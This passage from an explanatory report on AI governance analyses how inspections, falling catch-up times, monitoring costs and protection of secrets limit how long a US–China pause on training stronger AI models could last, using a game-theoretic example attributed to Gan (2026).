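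This answers the worry about stolen methods well, but it does less to protect the locations of data centres, which inspectors must know to look for undeclared ones. Both sides must also trust the equipment, and each will suspect that the other has tampered with it. Narrowing the question leaves more activity unchecked. For example, inspectors checking a limit on large training runs would not detect a team that was improving an existing model with little computing power.

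### How long an agreement could last

Even good inspections may work for only a limited time. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, considers a leading country and a follower that is six months behind. If the leader stopped, the follower would need 12 months to draw level, because it learns less from the leader as the gap closes. Now suppose both countries stop training stronger models but continue to install chips, so that their computing power doubles every six months. The gap in capability stays the same, but a follower that starts to cheat later has more chips to cheat with:

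| When the follower starts to cheat | Time it needs to catch up |
|---|---|
| At the start of the pause | 12 months |
| After 12 months | 8.6 months |
| After 24 months | 5.7 months |

Inspectors therefore have less and less time to notice cheating. In Gan's example, a country's payoff is 2.5 if both countries keep the agreement, 3.2 if it cheats successfully and 1 if both race. If inspectors catch it cheating in time, its payoff is only 1, because the other country starts racing too. If they do so with probability p, the expected payoff from cheating is 3.2 − 2.2p, which is no better than keeping the agreement once p reaches about 32 percent.

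The countries have to pay for more monitoring to keep p at 32 percent as the time to notice shrinks. Neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from the agreement. At the price Gan assumes, the cost reaches that limit 18.9 months into the pause, when the catch-up time falls to 6.9 months. The agreement can last at least 31.8 months if monitoring costs half as much, but it cannot begin if monitoring costs twice as much.

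Gan makes clear that these dates illustrate the argument and do not predict how long a real treaty would last, because the values are assumptions. The example also favours the treaty by requiring only enough monitoring to remove the incentive to cheat. That takes a 32 percent chance of detection, so a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. Cutting this to 10 percent would require six times as much monitoring at the start, which is more than three times what either country would pay for.

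Closer rivals have even less time. A follower six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, so no agreement could start at the monitoring cost Gan assumes. This is a warning for Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project for the United States and China to pause for five years from 2035. Gan finds that the pause could last longer if monitoring became cheaper, or if both countries also promised to do the same safety research and let inspectors check it. In the earlier example, such a promise extends the agreement from 18.9 to 25.5 months.

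Gan counts the resources that monitoring consumes but not the secrets it might reveal. To add Coe and Vaynman's argument to the example, suppose that each country loses 0.5 in secrets by admitting inspectors, whether or not anyone cheats. Each then has 1 left for monitoring instead of 1.5. The shortest workable catch-up time rises from 6.9 to 10.3 months, and the agreement lasts a little under six months. Narrower inspections would therefore make an agreement easier to sign and, by protecting secrets, keep both countries willing to devote resources to monitoring for longer.

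The two countries could also limit the number of chips they install. If computing power stopped growing when the pause began, a cheating follower would need more than 12 months to catch up, however long the pause had lasted. But companies use the same chips to serve their customers, so both governments would have to give up commercial growth as well as stronger models.
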